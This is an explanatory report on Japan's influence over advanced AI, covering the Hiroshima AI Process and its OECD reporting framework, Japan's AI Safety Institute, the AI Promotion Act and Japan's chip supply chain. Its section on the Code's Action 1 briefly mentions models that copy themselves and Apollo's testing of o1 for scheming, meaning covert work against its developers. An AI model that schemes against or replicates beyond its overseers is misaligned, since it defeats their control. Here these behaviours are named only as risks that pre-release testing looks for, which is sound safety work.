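# Japan's influence on advanced AI: the Hiroshima Process, the AI Promotion Act and Rapidus

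## Japan's position in AI and three views of its influence

Japan supplies much of the machinery and many of the materials that other countries use to make computer chips. But it has no frontier developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 its governments have still claimed a say in how the world builds and governs advanced AI. They do so as a middle power, a state with economic or diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China.

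Japan's main instruments, by date:

- 2022: Japanese companies set up Rapidus, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) funds.
- July 2023: METI began to require export licences for advanced chipmaking equipment.
- December 2023: the G7 completed the Hiroshima AI Process framework, with a Code of Conduct of 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI.
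- February 2024: the government opened the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which works on evaluating AI safety.
- February 2025: the OECD opened the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which organisations publish how they carry out the Code.
- May 2025: parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which as enacted contains no penalties.
- December 2025: the government adopted its first AI Basic Plan under the Act, and it revised the plan in July 2026.

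Late in 2026 the government outlined penalties for the Act, and Rapidus put back its chips for AI data centres.

### Money, chips and models

The Japanese government will declare the aim of becoming a leading AI nation, behind only the United States and China, when it revises its national security documents by the end of the year, according to Jiji Press (2026) in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China*. In its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), published in May, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) conceded that Japan still trails the major countries badly in AI investment, corporate adoption and depth of talent.

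Japan's largest public commitment to a domestic AI model goes to Noetra, a company that began work in July 2026 with 44 corporate backers, including SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The state will give it up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years, starting with 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026 and tying the rest to progress, as Chen (2026) reported in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*. SoftBank has invested 5.4 trillion yen in OpenAI, an American frontier developer, and plans to add about $30 billion, according to Wu (2026) in *Japan's Three Robot Giants Join Forces*, a Chinese-language report that draws on Nikkei Business. SoftBank's existing investment in OpenAI is more than five times the most the state has promised Noetra.

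Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes on AI and middle powers, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build a model at the frontier. He called the figure an educated guess. Noetra's support is about a hundredth of that sum per year, so it is a much smaller project even if his estimate is several times too high.

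Japan's computing capacity is growing from a low base and relies on American parts. Noetra plans a cluster of 27,500 Rubin processors from the American chip designer Nvidia, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project*. Construction is due to start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028, according to Chang (2026) in *From AI Consumer to AI Producer*, a Chinese-language commentary. In October 2026 the energy company JERA, Dell and a third partner announced a $15 billion, 400-megawatt data centre in Chiba. It should open in stages from 2028, according to Wu's *Japan Pushes an AI Sovereignty Strategy* (2026). For comparison, Leicht thinks a middle power that wants to interest American developers should be able to offer them about a gigawatt within one to two years.

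Several Japanese companies train their own models. NTT, the telecommunications group, presented its tsuzumi model to the LDP in November 2025 as purely domestic and economical. Preferred Networks has built the PLaMo family of models, and SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions has built the Sarashina family.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, is the best known abroad, and until now it has mostly built on other people's models. Its system Fugu, launched in June 2026, hands parts of a task to models from various labs and combines their answers (Sakana AI, *Sakana Fugu*). Another product, Namazu, adapts models that Meta and DeepSeek have released for anyone to download (Faisal, 2026, *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*). The company announced Sawara, a model it will train from scratch itself, only in October 2026. It hopes to release a small version in spring 2027 (Sakana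 AI, 2026). *Sakana AI Secures $135M Series B Funding* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) lists In-Q-Tel, the venture fund that serves the US intelligence agencies, among the investors in the company's $135 million funding round.

Japan ran a deficit of about 6.6 trillion yen in digital trade in 2025, according to a Nikkei Business figure cited by Wu. Japan cannot easily turn to Chinese suppliers instead. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using some of Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export rules, so a Japanese company cannot choose them on price alone.

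### From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty"

The domestic debate is about how to respond to this dependence. "Sovereign AI" generally means that a country builds and runs AI with its own models, data and computers. In the White Paper, the LDP argued that this is a poor strategy if it means only owning a domestic general-purpose model. It proposed "AI sovereignty" instead, under which Japan would look at the whole supply chain from chips and electricity to applications, decide which parts it must control, and rely on friendly countries for the others. The LDP defined this as neither full domestic production nor full dependence.

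In practice, the party wants defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and advanced research to use data, computing and models that would keep working if a foreign supplier cut Japan off. For ordinary commercial use, it would have Japan buy the best technology available, wherever it comes from. The party also said that protecting itself is not enough, and that Japan must become a country the world's AI industry cannot leave out.

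The same White Paper does not fully keep to this distinction. It calls on METI to use the 387.3 billion yen to establish, by 2027, a base for AI agents that matches the world's top models on a general performance index. This target is very close to the race that the party had just called too narrow a goal. The date is also awkward because Noetra's own cluster opens in June 2028, so the company would have to reach the target on other machines.

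Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, has described the project as Japan's last chance. Chang, who quotes him, objects that a "domestic" model whose computing depends entirely on Nvidia is only partly domestic. This objection is stronger against the slogan of sovereign AI than against the LDP's version, which accepts foreign hardware as long as Japan holds something its suppliers need.

David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, gave a different reason for caution at the company's October symposium, calling foundation models one of the fastest-depreciating financial assets in history. He argued that a country with limited resources should do more with less, since he does not believe that ever more data and computing are the only way forward. Sakana's own business is based on this approach.

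### Japan as broker

Hiroki Habuka, a research professor at Kyoto University, argues in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025) that Japan can act as a broker, or "trusted nexus", between the European Union and the United States. The EU imposes legal duties on providers of high-risk AI. The US wants technological dominance and, under its 2025 action plan, to export its own standards along with its technology. Neither is likely to adopt the other's rules.

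Habuka's argument rests on what Japan shares with the United States and the EU. Like the United States, Japan regulates by sector and use, mostly through existing law. It shares much of the EU's view of good practice, such as risk management, documentation and transparency, but offers as guidance what the EU makes compulsory. Common principles could therefore support both the American and EU systems without requiring either to change its law. Habuka contrasts this with the American approach: "Japan aims for interoperability based on the premise of diverse values." Interoperability here means that national rules are compatible enough for a company to work under several at once.

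Habuka cites the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on 12 guiding principles and the 11 actions of the Code of Conduct, as proof that the method works. The agreement shows that Japan can get governments to sign a shared text, but not whether the text commits them to much, and weak commitments are easier to agree on. Habuka has also worked on the policy himself. According to his CSIS profile, he worked on digital governance at METI and was a lead author of its white papers on "agile governance", the approach he recommends.

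The LDP makes the larger claim that Japan's work laid the foundation for the OECD's AI principles. It cites the principles for AI development that Japan proposed at the G7 in 2016, the human-centred principles Japan adopted in 2019, and its promotion of "data free flow with trust" at the G20 summit in Osaka that year. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, a month before the Osaka summit, so Japan's earlier principles may have influenced them but the summit could not have. The party also wrote that other countries now consult the AI Promotion Act as a model. It wants Japan to host the international AI summit in fiscal 2028 and to lead talks among governments on how to audit especially powerful models and contain any that become a threat.

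The government's draft revision of the AI Basic Plan also promises closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and its implications for cyberattacks in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Bing Chomprasob, who represents the World Economic Forum in Japan, writes in *Japan in a world of rising middle powers* (2026) that middle powers are taking on pivotal roles as the old order comes under strain. ThePrint's reprint of the essay (2026) introduces Japan as a peer with "both the technological capability and strategic intent to lead".

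Research on a comparable effort suggests that brokerage has limits. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, examines the voluntary summits on military AI led by the Netherlands and South Korea. It finds that the summits have room to experiment that formal UN bodies lack, but that their influence is limited because major powers stayed out. The Hiroshima Process includes the United States, through the G7, but not China.

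Ria Shibata's *Japan's Middle Power Ambitions and the Weight of History* (2026) defines middle powers as states with "influence exceeding their material power", which they exert by shaping norms. Shibata argues that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's statement of November 2025, which linked a Taiwan crisis to Japan's right of collective self-defence, made China's claims of Japanese militarism newly credible. The paper is not about AI, but a broker needs the trust of the parties, and by Shibata's account Japan's relations with China, the largest AI power in Asia, have worsened, whatever Japan's standing in Washington and Brussels.

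### Japan as indispensable supplier

On a second view, Japan's influence comes more from its factories than from its diplomacy. No country makes an advanced chip alone. A country that holds a chokepoint, a step that few firms can perform, can in principle deny others access to it, so they have reason to consult that country. The LDP calls this "strategic indispensability". As evidence, it puts Japan's share of the world market at 28% for chipmaking equipment overall, second to the United States, and at 53% for the main materials, the highest of any country. Japan's shares are much higher in particular products.

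| Product | Japan's world market share (LDP) |
|---|---|
| Wafer-making equipment | 72% |
| Cleaning equipment | 68% |
| Logic-chip testers | 76% |
| Photoresist (the light-sensitive coating that carries the circuit pattern) | 78% |
| Fluorine gas mixtures | 92% |
| Carbonyl sulphide | 97% |
| Buffer coating and rewiring materials | 98% |

These shares are large, though the party admits that the equipment shares are tending to shrink. Market share is also only a rough guide to power, because leverage in a dispute depends on how long the customer would need to find or build a substitute. A 97% share of a gas that others could learn to make in two years gives Japan less leverage than a smaller share of a machine that they could not learn to make in that time.

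Rapidus would also give Japan a domestic chip foundry. The government aims for sales of chips made in Japan to reach 15 trillion yen in 2030 and 40 trillion yen in 2040.

Western think-tanks give similar advice to middle powers in general. One of Chatham House's "pragmatic" paths is specialisation, in which a state tries to dominate one segment of the supply chain to gain leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China at every level and need enough bargaining power "to prevent dependence from becoming subordination". It argues that their best opening is in physical and industrial AI, the use of AI in robots, vehicles and factories.

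Japan starts from a strong position in robotics, with about 70% of the world market for industrial robots, according to Wu. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reported that the government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Fanuc and Yaskawa, robot makers that normally compete, are building a shared training dataset for a model that combines vision, touch, language and movement.

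The LDP itself sees weaknesses in Japan's position. Factory data is scattered among companies in incompatible formats. The newest self-driving systems learn the whole task from camera image to steering command, but Japanese developers mostly still use older systems. The party fears that carmakers will end up locked in to a foreign supplier, without control over the models that run their cars.

In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge cites the episode as a case of leverage that backfired. Judith Dada's article in the Economist, as summarised by guywj in *The Future's Not Set*, concludes that such chokepoints are fragile individually. She proposes that countries pool them to negotiate jointly for access to American frontier models, combining Japan's equipment, the Netherlands'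 lithography machines, South Korea's memory chips, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and British security expertise. Nobody has yet built such a coalition, and its members would have to accept risks for one another's benefit.

### Japan as rule-taker

The sceptics acknowledge Japan's factories but doubt that it can use them to gain influence over AI. Leicht argues that most discussion of AI policy is about keeping the benefits while limiting the risks, but that countries that build no frontier models get "the exact opposite" by default: the risks still reach them, and most of the gains go elsewhere.

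The best evidence for this view came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching them off worldwide, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. Access returned about 1 July, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls, which it had never explained, according to Zafar (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. The Japanese government had no formal part in the decisions that cut off and restored Japanese users' access. Sakana AI used the gap to offer an alternative, as Constantin (2026) described in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. But Fugu, the system it released in June, works by calling other labs' models, so it spreads the dependence across labs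 without ending it.

Leicht himself thinks people read too much into the affair. He points out that Americans also lost access, so Washington did not favour its own market over its allies'. His argument fits the outcome better than the order itself, which singled out foreigners. Americans lost access because Anthropic chose to shut everyone out. A company able to check its users' nationality might have kept its American customers.

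Leicht does not conclude that countries like Japan are powerless. He names the Japanese, South Koreans and Europeans as good at occupying bottlenecks, and *A roadmap for AI middle powers* (2025) urges such states to make a strategic contribution that gives great powers a reason to share access. But the bargain he recommends is modest. A middle power would host data centres for American developers and ask in return for the same models that the US market gets. He prefers a contract with the company, because Washington may reopen a government deal over an unrelated dispute. This bargain would secure the host's supply of models but give it no say in how developers build them or what limits those developers observe.

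A bolder option for countries in this position is to press for binding international limits on advanced AI. A state that bears the risks and earns little of the revenue would seem to lose least from such limits. Japan's LDP has moved partway toward this position. Its *AI White Paper 2024* called for a minimal legal framework for models that carry extreme risks, and the 2026 edition called for international talks on audits and containment, though it did not propose a treaty. Leicht argues against making binding limits the priority. In his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, he made "the case for pivoting from global governance to national interests", and he has doubted there that the conditions for preventative international limits will ever be met. His objection is about feasibility, so it does not address the view that the limits are necessary. Nor does a middle power make ever stronger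 models safer by securing its access to them.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to three questions of fact.

The broker view holds only if voluntary rules change what frontier developers do. The evidence for it would be stronger if a developer had tested, disclosed or held back something because of the Code of Conduct, and would not have done so under its own policies or another country's law. If companies sign up and merely describe their existing practice, Japan has brokered a common vocabulary without changing what they do.

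Japan may struggle to enforce its laws against foreign developers, because the models that matter most to it come from companies whose headquarters, staff and computers are largely in the United States. The LDP worries that Japan could know less than other governments in an emergency because it cannot force companies to answer its requests for information, and it has asked for penalties against those that refuse. Whether penalties would persuade an American developer to comply depends on how much the company has to lose in Japan and whether the US government would object.

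The supplier and rule-taker views disagree about whether manufacturing gives Tokyo leverage for its own ends. *Who controls compute supply chains* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places Japan at several chokepoints, but also between export controls that follow American policy and an unavoidable commercial dependence on China. If Japan withholds equipment only when Washington asks, it holds a real chokepoint but the United States decides when to use it. Supporting the supplier view requires a case in which Tokyo used its position, or credibly threatened to, and obtained something on AI that the United States would not otherwise have given.

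## Shared international rules: the Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Safety Institute

The Hiroshima AI Process began in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima told their ministers to draw up a common framework for advanced AI. On 30 October the G7 published 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop such systems and a Code of Conduct that expands the principles into 11 actions. In December the ministers added a version of the principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, with a twelfth on responsible use, and endorsed the whole as one framework. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, describes it as the first policy package of its kind that the G7 leaders agreed on.

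The G7 wrote the Code as a stopgap for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Each country could apply it in its own way. The G7 also promised tools to help hold organisations to account. Since then, Japan and its partners have worked mainly on recruiting more governments and getting companies to report.

### From a G7 text to a reporting system

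Japan launched the Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support the Hiroshima Process, including those outside the G7. By March 2026 it had 66 member countries and regions and 38 partner organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP is an advocacy group and one of the partners. Membership is voluntary and does not require governments to legislate.

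Japan continued its diplomacy on the Hiroshima Process in 2026. In February, its communications ministry co-hosted a session on the process in New Delhi with the OECD, Microsoft and the Indian company Infosys. In March, the Friends Group met in Tokyo and announced an action plan for the year.

Companies report through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that sets policy standards. In March 2024, G7 ministers asked it to find ways to monitor the Code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire between July and September that year with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and compliance firms, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The finished Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025 with 39 questions under seven themes.

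On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework, designed particularly with small and medium-sized firms in mind. Model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI can now focus on the questions relevant to their role. Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report each practice. The OECD also added questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

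### One action, from the Code to a company's answer

Action 1 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers risks before and after release. It recommends that developers combine their own testing with independent outside testing at several points, especially before a system goes on the market. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. The G7 lists dangers to look for, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

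The commitment is loosely worded. Organisations "commit to devote attention" to these dangers "as appropriate". The G7 set no minimum amount of testing and named no test result that should stop a release. It also wrote in the Code that organisations should not deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but it did not define "substantial".

The OECD turned the testing part of Action 1 into question 1c of its 2025 questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. It asked organisations to describe how they test whether a system is fit to move beyond development. It did not ask for the results, though in a later question it asked whether organisations publish them elsewhere.

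OpenAI described its testing fairly fully in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It wrote that it uses both human and automated red-teaming. Before launching GPT-4o, it gave successive versions over several months to more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Two independent evaluators examined a later model, o1. Apollo tested it for scheming (covertly working against its developers' intentions), and METR tested how well it could work on its own and do AI research.

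Readers can check some of OpenAI's answer against the GPT-4o and o1 system cards it links to, which are the safety documents published with each model. METR or Apollo could also object in public if OpenAI misdescribed their work. But there is no way to find out what the testers saw that OpenAI left out, or whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. The answer also doesn't establish that newer models got as much outside testing as GPT-4o, which was already 11 months old when OpenAI filed.

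Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answered the same question with one sentence referring readers to a section of its Transparency Hub. Most of its other answers also refer readers to the hub. On the hub page, *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic describes its pre-deployment testing in a single sentence, saying that it tests new models thoroughly before releasing them. Anthropic publishes long system cards elsewhere, so the short answer does not mean it tests less than OpenAI. But the Hiroshima report adds almost nothing to what Anthropic had already published, and the company can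 rewrite the linked page at any time after filing.

### Who has filed

The number of reports differs from source to source, mostly because they counted at different dates.

| Reports | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 17 | CAIDP's list for April 2025, which lacks two of the organisations on the OECD's list |
| 19 | The first batch, which the OECD published in April 2025 |
| 20 | The first batch plus TELUS Digital, which filed in May 2025; the basis of the OECD's 2025 analysis |
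| 24 | All reports up to late November 2025 |
| 25 | The whole first round, after Infosys filed on 29 December 2025 |
| 35 | Reports under version 2.0 up to 30 November 2026 |

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks*, published in September 2025, covers 20 organisations. The last five of the 25 first-round reports came in after it was published, so the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page is wrong to describe all 25 as part of the 2025 analysis.

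Japanese organisations filed the most reports in the first round, with nine of the first 24, while US organisations filed seven. Under version 2.0, France leads with ten reports, Japan has eight and the United States has seven, according to the OECD's public list. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so filing may depend a good deal on which government is promoting it.

The organisations that have filed reports range from large AI companies to a Korean preparatory school and RATP, the Paris transport operator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft filed in both rounds, and Google filed in 2025 and probably again in 2026. More than 50 organisations had pledged by the end of May to use the new version, and about 20 had done so six months later. Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and the French developer Mistral were among those yet to file. They may still do so, since the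 OECD will accept reports for its next analysis until 15 January 2027.

Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok, are American and eligible to file, but have done so in neither round. No Chinese developer has filed either. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions. The absence of Chinese developers is a serious gap, because the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and Japanese companies such as Sakana AI build on them.

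The eligibility rule also excludes organisations in some of Japan's partner countries. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations could not file, including Indonesia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates.

### What the reports contain

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises its 2025 analysis, describes wide variety among organisations. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, as in OpenAI's framework. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses provided the information mainly in contracts. Most organisations told users when they were dealing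 with AI, but few widely used watermarks or similar technical labels.

The new questions on agents came closer to measuring what organisations do, though the answers are self-reported. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations that filed between June and September 2026 build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and systems that an agent can reach. This finding is useful because the damage an agent can do depends largely on that access, and a reader could hardly have put the figure together from company websites.

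### The criticism and the reply

The OECD's secretariat checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it does not assess the substance of the report, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The penalty for giving inaccurate information, or for acting out of line with the report, is that the secretariat may remove the organisation from its online list of participants. Somebody else would probably have to expose the discrepancy first.

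Bogen and colleagues, most of whom work at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third made heavy use of links. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all submitted reports and are donors to Brookings, so Brookings has no obvious motive to disparage the reporting exercise.

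The same study also found that companies under intense public scrutiny, which had the most capacity to answer in detail, sometimes gave less detail than others and pointed to documents they already controlled. Smaller organisations, with less on their websites, tended to answer the questions directly. The process therefore seems to draw the most new information from companies whose models matter least for the dangers listed in Action 1, which complicates the broker view of Japan's influence.

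CAIDP welcomed the process but told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not protect human rights, and urged governments to write the principles into enforceable law. Companies like the arrangement partly because it is not legally binding. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) praised a common format for sharing information "at the discretion of individual organizations". Companies that took part also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty. Their concern is reasonable, because a ranking of unverified reports would reward good writing. But if outsiders cannot tell strong practice from weak, filing a report does little for a careful developer's reputation.

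The best reply to the critics is that the process gives governments shared questions before they can agree on shared laws. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a mapping exercise by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements that EU rules also cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU text, which is a little under half of all the questions. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can reuse much of it in a public report. A proposal in Japan would also count Hiroshima reports towards duties under Japanese law.

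This is the kind of interoperability Habuka hopes for. However, the evidence in CeSIA's example is first produced to meet a legal duty in Europe and then reused in the voluntary report. In that case the pressure to comply comes from the EU, and the Hiroshima Process makes compliance more visible.

### Effects on developers

No frontier developer is publicly known to have tested a model differently, delayed it or withheld it because of the Code. The benefits that organisations report are administrative. Some told the OECD that writing their reports had clarified who was responsible for what, improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff, and let them compare themselves with their peers. These benefits are worthwhile, and clearer responsibility could eventually lead to better testing, but nobody has yet shown that it has.

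Companies' stated reasons for filing are consistent with this. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, most of them Japanese, and found that each wrote for particular audiences. Companies writing for international bodies, for instance, typically wanted to be visible and to show that they were aligned with international norms, according to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*.

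Timing also suggests that the Code did not have a large effect on the leading developers. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, two months before the Hiroshima summit, so the outside testing described in its 2025 report began before the Code existed. Anthropic's hub lists the Code among several "related commitments" for the same set of practices, so those practices cannot be credited to any one commitment.

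Where outside rules shaped what companies do, European law may have mattered more. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'* (Hersey, 2025) notes that the companies' reports emphasise EU legislation's influence on how the companies govern AI.

The OECD could gather better evidence with fairly little effort. Bogen and colleagues recommend asking companies how their practices have changed over time, whether because of the Hiroshima Process or something else, and which parts of a report an outsider has audited. Organisations that file every year will also leave a series of dated answers, which outsiders can compare with what the companies later did, but only if the answers are in the report and not behind a link.

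### The AI Safety Institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute works with other governments on how to test AI models, which gives Japan a more technical way to shape shared rules. The government opened the institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The institute is not a regulator and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. The government plans to expand its role.

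In September 2024 AISI published two guides, one on what to evaluate in an AI system and one on how to red-team it. The evaluation guide covers ten topics, including toxic output, disinformation, fairness, privacy and security. AISI wrote it for companies that develop or provide systems based on large language models, a group that includes many more Japanese firms than the few that train such models.

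AISI also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the EU founded in November 2024. In a joint exercise led by Singapore, members tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese, to see how well the models' safeguards worked outside English. Japan has an interest in this question, and an institute in Tokyo can judge Japanese answers better than one in London or Washington. But anyone could download the two models, so the exercise did not need a developer's permission.

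A safety institute needs the developer's permission to test a frontier model before its release. In its 2025 Hiroshima report, OpenAI gave the American and British institutes as examples of its outside testers, and wrote that it had signed voluntary agreements with both in August 2024. It did not mention Japan's AISI in that answer, although Japan had started the Hiroshima Process. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with AISI in October 2025, when it opened its Tokyo office. The memorandum commits the two to work together on evaluation methods, but does not give AISI the right to test Anthropic's models before release.

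## Domestic law: the AI Promotion Act and the plan to add penalties

Japan's domestic AI law, like the Hiroshima Process, relies on cooperation. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Eighteen months after the vote, the government outlined a bill that would add penalties for some providers of highly capable AI.

### Why Japan chose a light law

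The government's case for a light law comes largely from the *Interim Report* of the AI Strategy Council, an advisory panel, and its study group on AI rules. The two bodies published it in February 2025 after hearing from 15 researchers, companies and others.

The panel compared penalties with soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that set expectations without legal penalties. Penalties let the authorities compel a company to act, but lawmakers have to define exactly what they are forbidding, which takes time, and penalties may hold back the industry. Ministries can rewrite guidelines quickly, but guidelines depend on companies' goodwill. The panel also identified a middle course, a law that states a duty without punishing breaches, and expected it to have some effect on companies in Japan and abroad.

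The panel concluded that the state should restrict companies by law only where it could not expect voluntary efforts to work. One reason was that Japanese companies are known for careful compliance, and the panel feared that new rules would make them hold back on research and products more than the rules required.

This argument is weaker for foreign companies, because the panel had no comparable reason to expect them to follow a duty without penalties. The panel acknowledged that these companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. It wanted any rules to cover them too, through their Japanese branches if necessary, so that domestic companies would not be at a disadvantage.

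In its summary of the bill, the Cabinet Office justified the law by citing Japan's low AI investment and use, and public support for regulation. Japan ranked twelfth in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion compared with $67.2 billion in the United States, and only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% wanted regulation.

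The second set could equally support a stricter law. The panel cited a survey of 620 people who had little or no wish to use generative AI. About 22% said they would want to use it if there were a proper system for monitoring and auditing its use, so stronger oversight might increase adoption, at least among that group.

### How the Act works

The Act has 28 articles, most of which concern the government's own work. The prime minister chairs an AI Strategy Headquarters whose members are all the cabinet ministers, and the headquarters can ask other public bodies to cooperate. The main provisions are these:

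| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 7 | Businesses that use AI in their work must cooperate with national and local government policy |
| Article 13 | The government writes guidelines in line with international norms |
| Article 16 | The government gathers information, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and gives businesses guidance and advice |
| Article 18 | The government adopts an AI Basic Plan |
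| Supplementary Article 2 | The government reviews how the Act is working and takes any measures needed |

One Asia Lawyers (2026) note in *Japan's AI Legislation*, a Japanese-language newsletter, that only Article 7 is in substance addressed to companies, but the firm warns clients not to conclude that they can do nothing. Two sets of guidelines describe the conduct that the government expects. The headquarters adopted the Article 13 guidelines on 19 December 2025, and ministries published version 1.2 of the separate AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026. The panel had wanted the Article 13 guidelines to follow the Hiroshima Process, so Japan's international code also shapes its domestic guidance, and neither carries penalties.

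Another law firm, White & Case (2026), describes the Act as a continuation of Japan's soft-law policy rather than a major change. The government was still taking this approach in August 2026, when an expert panel approved its draft of non-binding transparency principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The principles respond to fears of copyright infringement and cover foreign companies. *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, called them gutted regulation that left rights holders behind.

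### The laws that already bind AI companies

The Act adds to a large body of existing law. The panel listed the risks of AI in a table beside the laws that cover them:

- The Criminal Code covers fraud, defamation and the creation of computer viruses, and a separate law bans unauthorised access to computers.
- The Copyright Act covers the training of a model to imitate a particular manga or anime character, and the sale of the resulting pictures.
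- The Act on the Protection of Personal Information covers training on personal data without consent.
- Product liability and road vehicle law cover accidents caused by faulty AI in a self-driving car.

Some of these laws have already applied to real cases. The panel mentions two users of generative AI, one who wrote a virus with it and another who used it to invent a woman and swindle people out of money. The panel found no existing law for one risk in its table, that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can).

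In July 2026, parliament passed amendments to the personal information law that ease limits on using personal data for AI development, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reported. The amendments also introduce administrative fines, which the government's bill aimed at businesses that repeatedly commit serious violations, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026). The law applies to companies abroad that handle the data of people in Japan while selling to them, as PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains. A foreign AI developer can therefore already face a Japanese fine over personal data, though not over dangerous capabilities.

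### Two Basic Plans in seven months

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and began revising it about six months later. According to Japan Herald, the government promised in the draft revision to cooperate more closely against AI-enabled cyberattacks and to help counter disinformation by supporting technology that detects AI-generated content.

The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July 2026. In it, the government committed to "active and constant" review of its AI rules, including the Act. The review clause had already allowed this, but the plan made it policy.

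### The turn of late 2026

The Cabinet Office set up a working group to review the rules. Its seven members were academics, lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. At the first meeting, on 28 October, members said that information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas and not in others, and one suggested that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. They also said the article was written for cases where harm had already happened, and doubted that the state could use it to ask about a danger that had not yet caused any. *AI Act Review* (2026), published by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site separate from the Jiji Press agency, summarises the minutes.

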